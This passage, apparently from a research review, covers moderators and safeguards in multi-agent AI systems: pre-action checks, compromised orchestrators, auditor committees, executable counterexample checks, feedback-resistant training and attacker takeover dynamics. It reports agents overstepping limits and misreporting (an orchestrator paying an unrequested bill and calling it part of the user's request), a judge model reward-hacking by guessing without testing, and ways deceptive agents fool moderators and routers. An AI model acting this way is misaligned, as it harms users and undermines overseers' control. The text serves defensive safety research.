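A banking task shows why actions need their own check. The user asked only for an address update, but a tampered file led the agents to open an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill but updated only the address. In the debate, two of the five debaters first recommended paying the bill, and after one round all five recommended it. The orchestrator updated the address, paid the bill, and described the payment as part of the user's request. A moderator that checked only whether the address was correct would have approved the result.

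### Checking actions before they take effect

A moderator for actions has to rule before the agent acts. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes a verifier that reviews each proposed action, and the agent revises its plan until the verifier accepts it or a limit is reached. But the verifier can miss the main problem. In one example, it questioned the date range of some financial data but not whether the user had agreed to share it. It caught the missing consent after another component summarised the situation in general terms.

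Checking each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. For instance, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they may reveal the key. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in a queue until the system has checked the whole sequence.

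The test of Cordon used 45 workflows designed to contain such risks. An agent with no protection carried out the harmful action in all 45, checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Tasks took 22.7% longer on average when every held action received approval. The approvals followed a preset policy, so a person could take longer.

In a feedback loop, the same method could hold the generator's actions until the moderator had ruled on the critique that prompted them. The moderator would also need to compare those actions with the user's request. The Cordon tests did not include a judge or a moderator, so they do not show how well this would work.

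Undoing an action afterwards is less reliable. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a tool must save what it needs for the undo before it acts, since a deleted database cannot be restored without a copy. Some actions, such as external emails and payments, cannot be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If a moderator later finds that a stored critique was false, the system can list the actions that relied on it.

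### When the moderator itself is at fault

A moderator protects many exchanges at once, so a fault in it affects all of them. Huang and colleagues' experiments with faulty agents suggested that faults in senior roles do more harm. In MADBench, an attacker who controlled the orchestrator succeeded every time, whether the goal was a wrong answer or an unauthorised action.

A moderator that can only block or pass critiques can do less damage than the MADBench orchestrator, which writes the final answer and controls every write. At worst, it passes every misleading critique and blocks every useful one. In the accuracy formula, b is then 0 and f is 1, so accuracy is p(1 − s).

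GPT-4o's accuracy on school science questions, with a hypercritical judge that invents studies, is 52.6%, only two points below the 54.6% it would score with no moderator. With the persuasive judge, o3-mini's accuracy on graduate-level science would fall from about 64% to 49.5%, because the moderator would block many useful corrections. Developers can therefore limit the harm by not letting the moderator write answers or use tools.

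An attacker can exploit a moderator without controlling it, since a persuasive critique can deceive an honest one. An honest moderator may also follow a faulty rule, such as upholding any critique with a genuine citation, and would then make the same mistake in every dispute where the rule applies.

### Several moderators, or a person

With several moderators, an attacker must control more than one. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of controlling each of three moderators, the chance of controlling a majority would be 0.7%. The advantage shrinks if the moderators share a prompt, a provider or a set of documents that the attacker can alter.

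In *MAS-Shield*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both a single auditor and a committee. On common-sense questions, attacks lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 67.2%, averaged over five ways of connecting the agents. The single auditor brought accuracy back up to 81.4%, and the committee brought it to 89.7%.

The committee saves work by checking only the most influential agents. Three small models, drawn at random from the pool of auditors, screen each message. If any flags a message, a panel of larger models votes on it. Across four sets of questions, the committee recovered 92.5% of the lost accuracy, with over 70% less delay than existing methods. The design assumes that an attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors, which means at most one of the six in this test.

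A committee gives less protection against mistakes that its members share. Kohli tested a nine-model panel and found that adding similar models could not make it worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

The system could instead refer disputes to a person whenever the moderators disagree. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items, so this rule would have sent 68% of the items to a person. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so ordinary disputes might need fewer referrals. The rule would also have missed every item on which all nine models gave the same wrong label. A referral rule based on the size of the possible harm would at least catch a payment that every moderator had wrongly approved.

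### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Harm can also get through without an attacker if each agent assumes the problem is someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, for each of five Anthropic models. A project manager divided each software job among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible.

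The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The share caught was lower by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only 1 to 5 with the two other models. On the second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points). A more capable model therefore did not reliably make a safer team.

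The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped much more on the sepsis job. The table shows the average safety gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

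| Set-up | Gain, sepsis | Gain, news recommender | Sepsis gain linked to checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

On the recommender job, the lead alone made no significant difference, and checking explained little of the gap. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, so the set-ups caused the gains. The percentages in the last column are weaker evidence because the researchers observed the checking but did not control it, and because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

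A moderator that rules only on critiques is more like the reviewers than the safety lead. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could repair it, but such a moderator would miss any fault that no critique mentioned.

### Whether a moderator makes other agents careless

A generator might check its work less carefully if it expects a moderator to catch mistakes. The closest test is in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), which gave three models a problem that required linking three facts, along with a misleading answer. In some runs, the prompt announced that another model would check the response and correct errors. The announcement changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

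Larger losses were common only when the prompt mentioned two or more checkers and stated they all agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 23% on one dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Those losses probably came more from pressure to agree than from reduced care. The checkers were also fictional, and their stated job was to correct the response, whereas a moderator rules on critiques.

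Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared code-review teams with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or neither. Every team found at least one of three planted errors in every run. That was the maximum score, so this measure could not show whether a leader made the others less careful.

The results from Srinivasan and colleagues do not settle the question either. Teams with a safety lead tested their programs more often, but the measure records only whether any agent ran a test, so the lead could have done all the extra testing while the other coders did less.

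The risk of carelessness is therefore mostly inferred from how teams behave. To test it directly, researchers could tell only some generators and judges that a moderator is present, then compare the two groups' first answers and critiques from before the moderator rules.

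## Executable checks and generators trained to resist bad critiques

A moderator's opinion on a dispute between two models can be wrong for the same reasons as theirs. Developers can rely less on the moderator by testing critiques against something outside the models, such as the output of a program. They can also make the generator harder to mislead by training it or by controlling how much influence each critic has.

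### Evidence and opinion

You et al. distinguish two kinds of evaluator by what they base their verdicts on. An ordinary judge computes verdict = J(answer, context), so its verdict depends on the text it receives and what it learned in training. An "agentic" judge works in steps. It takes an action, such as running a test or opening a file, records the result, and uses its findings to inform later steps. It then reaches a verdict from everything it has recorded. To count as agentic, a judge must take at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reassesses a judgement using another check's findings or reasoning. Extra calls, a new role name or a vote do not qualify on their own.

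This definition is too loose for a defence against misleading critiques, because a moderator could meet it by reading a critique and reassessing its reasoning without looking anything up. To catch a well-argued falsehood, the moderator needs a result that neither party wrote, such as a program's output, a database record or a page that the judge did not choose.

### A bug report that has to run

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built such a test for competitive programming, where a program must handle every legal input within time and memory limits. They trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge these programs. It reads the problem and the program, runs its own tests and returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and, for most suspected faults, a short script. The script prints a counterexample, an input that should make the program fail.

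ARBITER never sees the official tests or a reference solution. A separate system checks its script afterwards:

1. It runs the script to produce the input.
2. A validator confirms that the input obeys the rules in the problem statement.
3. The system runs both the program and a reference solution on that input.
4. The counterexample succeeds if the program crashes, exceeds a limit or gives an output that a checker rejects.

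One program had passed every official test for a problem about building an array that satisfies minimum and maximum constraints. It used zero to mean "no constraint", but zero was also a legal constraint. ARBITER's script tested the program on a case that required a one-element array with a minimum of zero. The program reported that no such array existed, but [0] works, as anyone can confirm without trusting ARBITER's opinion.

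A false report fails the same check. In another of the problems, a grid holds numbers that can only increase, and the program must report the largest total in any square window of a given size. One correct program relies on that rule and never lowers its recorded maximum. A malicious judge might claim that the maximum can become outdated and attach an input in which a number falls. The program would give a wrong answer on that input, and a moderator that overlooked the rule might uphold the critique, but the validator rejects the input as illegal. If the judge tries a legal input instead, the program's output matches the reference solution's and the report still fails. The check ignores the judge's diagnosis, so better arguments would not help.

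If the validator, checker and reference solution are sound, no false report against a fully correct program can pass the check. The catch rate b is then 100%, and the loop can't do worse than the generator alone, even on an easy task. However, the check also rejects useful critiques whose counterexamples fail. Three programmers audited 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Where the code compiled and ARBITER supplied a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A wrong diagnosis can pass only if the program has some other fault.

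These figures suggest a false-block rate f of about 28%. If a check this good existed for school science questions, it would raise GPT-4o's accuracy in the earlier example from 96.5% to 98.0%, whereas the moderator with b = 0.7 and f = 0.2 lowered it to 85%. However, the audit makes the check look somewhat better than it is. The auditors counted a bug claim against an officially accepted program as correct only if a valid counterexample supported it, so 37 of the 65 wrong diagnoses failed the check by definition.

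Even strong judges need such a check. On the harder half of the problems, ARBITER rejected about 33% of the correct programs, and GPT-5.5, which found the most counterexamples overall, rejected about 20%. None of these rejections came with a working counterexample, because the researchers reclassified a program as incorrect if a counterexample broke it.

### Which part of the feedback helped

Deng and colleagues gave different parts of ARBITER's output to two models that were revising programs. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the 12 hardest problems, after one or eight submissions to the official judge.

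| Feedback | GPT-OSS-120B, one | GPT-OSS-120B, eight | Qwen3.6 35B, one | Qwen3.6 35B, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting program | 12.8 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| None, after revision | 21.8 | 28.5 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Official verdict and score | 20.5 | 35.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and script | 26.3 | 35.8 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 32.8 | 39.1 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
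| All three parts | 30.4 | 38.3 | 11.0 | 19.3 |

The diagnosis helped most. Across all difficulty levels, it scored higher than the script in 10 of 12 comparisons, and adding the script to the diagnosis lowered the score in nine. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a bug, 134 pointed to specific code and 88 also explained how to fix it. The script only prints an input, and the revising model never received the results when the checking system ran it. About half of the reviews of Qwen's programs and nearly three quarters of the reviews of GPT-OSS-120B's programs also lacked a script.

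With eight submissions, ARBITER's fallible diagnosis also helped more than the official verdict at every difficulty level, although the methods used different amounts of computation. In a test on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score was 385 with ARBITER's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold of 361, and 335 with the official judge's feedback.

The system therefore cannot check the most useful part of a critique. A feedback loop could run the counterexample first and pass on the diagnosis only if the counterexample succeeds. Deng and colleagues did not test this, since the revising models received ARBITER's feedback unfiltered. Even with this filter, a malicious judge could pair a real counterexample with a harmful fix. The fix could damage working parts of a faulty program, but not a fully correct program, which has no real counterexamples.

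Training also showed why a judge shouldn't rely on opinions alone. In one run, where 85% of the training programs were faulty, the researchers rewarded ARBITER only for the right verdict. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, while accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model was apparently becoming a hypercritical judge that guessed "faulty" without testing. In the final version, a working counterexample earned 0.75 out of 1 point, while correctly judging the program faulty earned only 0.05.

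### What a check costs and where none exists

ARBITER generates between 35,000 and 47,000 tokens per program, at an estimated cost of $0.0045. The same base model without tools costs about a quarter as much, so a moderator that only reads the dispute would be cheaper. These estimates exclude the cost of input text and of the machines that run the tests.

Building the check takes more work. Experienced programmers wrote a validator for each of the 39 problems and custom checkers for six. The system also needs a reference solution, and a developer who already has one doesn't need the generator's program. Without one, a moderator can still confirm crashes and timeouts, but about two thirds or more of ARBITER's successful counterexamples exposed wrong outputs. The moderator could verify some of those directly, as with the array [0]. For others, it could write a slow but simple program and compare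 results on small inputs, as ARBITER did in its own tests.

Outside programming, a lookup can settle some disputes, such as the one over gold's symbol. Others, such as the petroleum question and the hiring scenario, still need a judgement even if an examiner has recorded the facts in advance.

A rule that every critique must come with an executable check would block all criticism of an essay or a hiring decision, leaving the generator without feedback. You et al. consider ordinary judges well suited to open-ended responses, and their comparison found uneven gains from agentic judges on preference-based benchmarks. Even when a check fails to show a fault, the answer may still be wrong, because the judge may have missed the input that exposes the fault.

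### Rewarding the right reaction to feedback

Training the generator can help when no check is available during a dispute, although the training needs questions with known answers. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for how its answer changed after feedback. The model answered a science question, received a short message and answered again. The message was opposing, neutral or supportive, and gave no information about the correct answer. The researchers mixed the three types to stop the model from treating tone as evidence.

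| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

An ordinary reward for the final answer is the same for the first two rows and the same for the last two, so a useful correction earns no more than an answer that was right all along. The new weights also slightly favour keeping an answer over changing it. On a question with two options, the model does best by keeping any answer that is more than 41% likely to be right, compared with 50% under an ordinary reward.

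The reward weights could encourage a model to answer wrongly at first, because it gets a higher reward for correcting a wrong answer than for being right twice. Xu and colleagues applied the reward mainly to the second response, which should limit this. First-answer accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so there is little sign that the model exploited the weights.

Across tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5 4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9B model. The table shows how each addition changed the 9B model's results, as percentages of all questions.

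| Version | First answer right | Corrected after feedback | Abandoned after feedback | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Reward for the change in correctness | 45.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| Separate weights for each outcome | 46.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
| More weight on the second response | 46.6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
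| Separate model chooses the final answer | 46.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Up to the fifth row, the training worked as a defence should, lowering the switch rate from about 6% to 4% and raising the recovery rate from about 5% to 15%. The last step adds a second model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final option. This raised accuracy further but also pushed the switch rate to about 10%, higher than before training. The second model seems to be deciding between answers, much as a moderator would, and it makes similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues say it is meant to consolidate the answer in a consistent form, but tidying the format would not make right answers wrong.

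Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections, but raising it to 0.4 reduced them sharply and made the model abandon more correct answers.

A trained generator needs no extra call for each critique, so it is cheaper to run than a moderator. However, a developer must be able to retrain the model, and the benefit may not extend beyond the kind of feedback used in training. ReCrit's messages contained no invented studies or selective quotations, so the results don't show whether the model would resist a judge that used them. Even the improved switch rates could be too high for easy tasks. A generator that started with 95% accuracy and had the switch and recovery rates in the fifth row would lose 3.4 points and regain only 0.8.

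Training the generator to resist bad critiques could instead lower the catch rate a moderator needs to break even. If training reduced GPT-4o's switch rate on school science from 45.5% to 10% without changing the recovery rate, the required catch rate would fall from 95% to 79%.

### Routing critiques between agents

*PEAR* needs no training. Five agents answer a question, then criticise and revise each other's answers over five rounds. Each agent reads two critiques per round and marks each one as accepted or rejected. A program then uses those decisions, together with the agents' answers and their stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, to choose who criticises whom in the next round. It scores each possible arrangement as

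0.4T − 0.7I − 0.7L

T is the share of links that carry a critique from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. I is the average influence of the agents sending critiques, and L is a penalty for senders with low confidence. After each round, an agent's new influence is half its old influence plus half the share of its critiques that others accepted. The router therefore tends to give a persuasive agent fewer listeners. Credibility scoring, by contrast, gives more weight to agents that appear to have contributed to good answers.

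Across four benchmarks and six models, PEAR averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the best fixed arrangement. Among the open-weight models, agents using PEAR changed a right answer to a wrong one in 9.6% of possible cases, compared with 11.1% to 12.7% under fixed arrangements. They also corrected wrong answers slightly more often. PEAR used about 32,300 tokens per question, at least ten times as many as a single model.

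The experiments measured how well honest agents work together. In one published example, only one of five agents was right at first. The router sent that agent's critique to the other four, and all of them switched to the correct answer. A deceiver could exploit the router to spread a lie in the same way by always claiming full confidence.

The influence penalty would take effect slowly. When a confident agent disagrees with an unsure one, the penalty outweighs the bonus only if the sender's influence exceeds 0.57. A deceiver whose critiques everyone accepted would have an influence of 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two. The router would therefore favour its messages for the first two of the five rounds and disfavour them after that.

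### Lowering trust in a stubborn agent

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model from sociology to explain how one agent can take over a group. The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes how agent i's opinion x changes in each round:

xᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢuᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢxᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t)]

Here uᵢ is agent i's original belief, and its stubbornness γᵢ is how strongly that belief continues to influence it. The parameter αᵢ is how much weight the agent gives its current opinion relative to its neighbours' opinions. The trust weight wᵢⱼ is agent j's share of the weight that agent i gives its neighbours, so an agent's trust weights add up to 1.

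In a group of four agents that all read each other, three begin certain of the right answer (x = 1), and an attacker always insists on a wrong one (x = 0). If the honest agents have γ = 0, α = 0.5 and equal trust in everyone, each round multiplies their belief in the right answer by 5/6. Their belief falls to 83%, 69%, 58% and then 48% over the first four rounds, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. The attacker needs no special knowledge or reputation to cause this, because it only has to keep repeating its answer.

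The next table compares two remedies in the same example. The last column shows how strongly an honest agent comes to believe the right answer when it takes the attacker's place, starting out wrong but listening to the others.

| Stubbornness of honest agents (γ) | Others' trust in the fourth agent | Honest agents' final belief, with attacker | Mistaken agent's final belief, without attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
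| 0 | 1/3 | 0% | 75% |
| 0 | 1/10 | 0% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 1/10 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 86% | 30% |

Making every agent more stubborn protects the group, but it also stops the mistaken agent from learning. At γ = 0.5, that agent still favours its wrong answer at the end. Moderate stubbornness with low trust in the attacker protects the group nearly as well and leaves the others open to correction. Lower trust alone only delays the takeover. After ten rounds, the honest agents' belief would be 60% instead of 16%.

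The equation describes language models' behaviour well, although they do not calculate their opinions this way. Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the stated beliefs of six models over ten rounds, and it explained 85% to 98% of the variation. They then tested groups of six agents, one of which had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The attack overturned 33% of the honest agents' correct answers when all the agents read one another's messages. The rate was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star-shaped network and 24% when it was at the edge. A moderator that relays every message occupies the centre, so an attacker that controlled it would have the strongest position.

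The system's owner sets the trust weights by periodically including questions with known answers and lowering the influence of agents that do badly on them. Abedini and colleagues report that this method significantly reduced successful attacks while preserving cooperation, and that it also worked against attackers that adapted. It takes fewer resources than adding agents but needs a supply of suitable test questions. As with credibility scoring, attackers can exploit it by building up a good record first.

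In this model, adjusting trust has no effect in a loop with one generator and one judge, because the judge is the generator's only neighbour and its trust weight is always 1. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a persistent judge would reduce the generator's belief in a correct answer to 33%. Adding a moderator that firmly supported the correct answer would raise that belief to 67% if the generator trusted the judge and moderator equally, or to 93% if it gave the moderator 90% of its trust. If the same critique misled the moderator, the belief would stay at 33% however the generator divided its trust.
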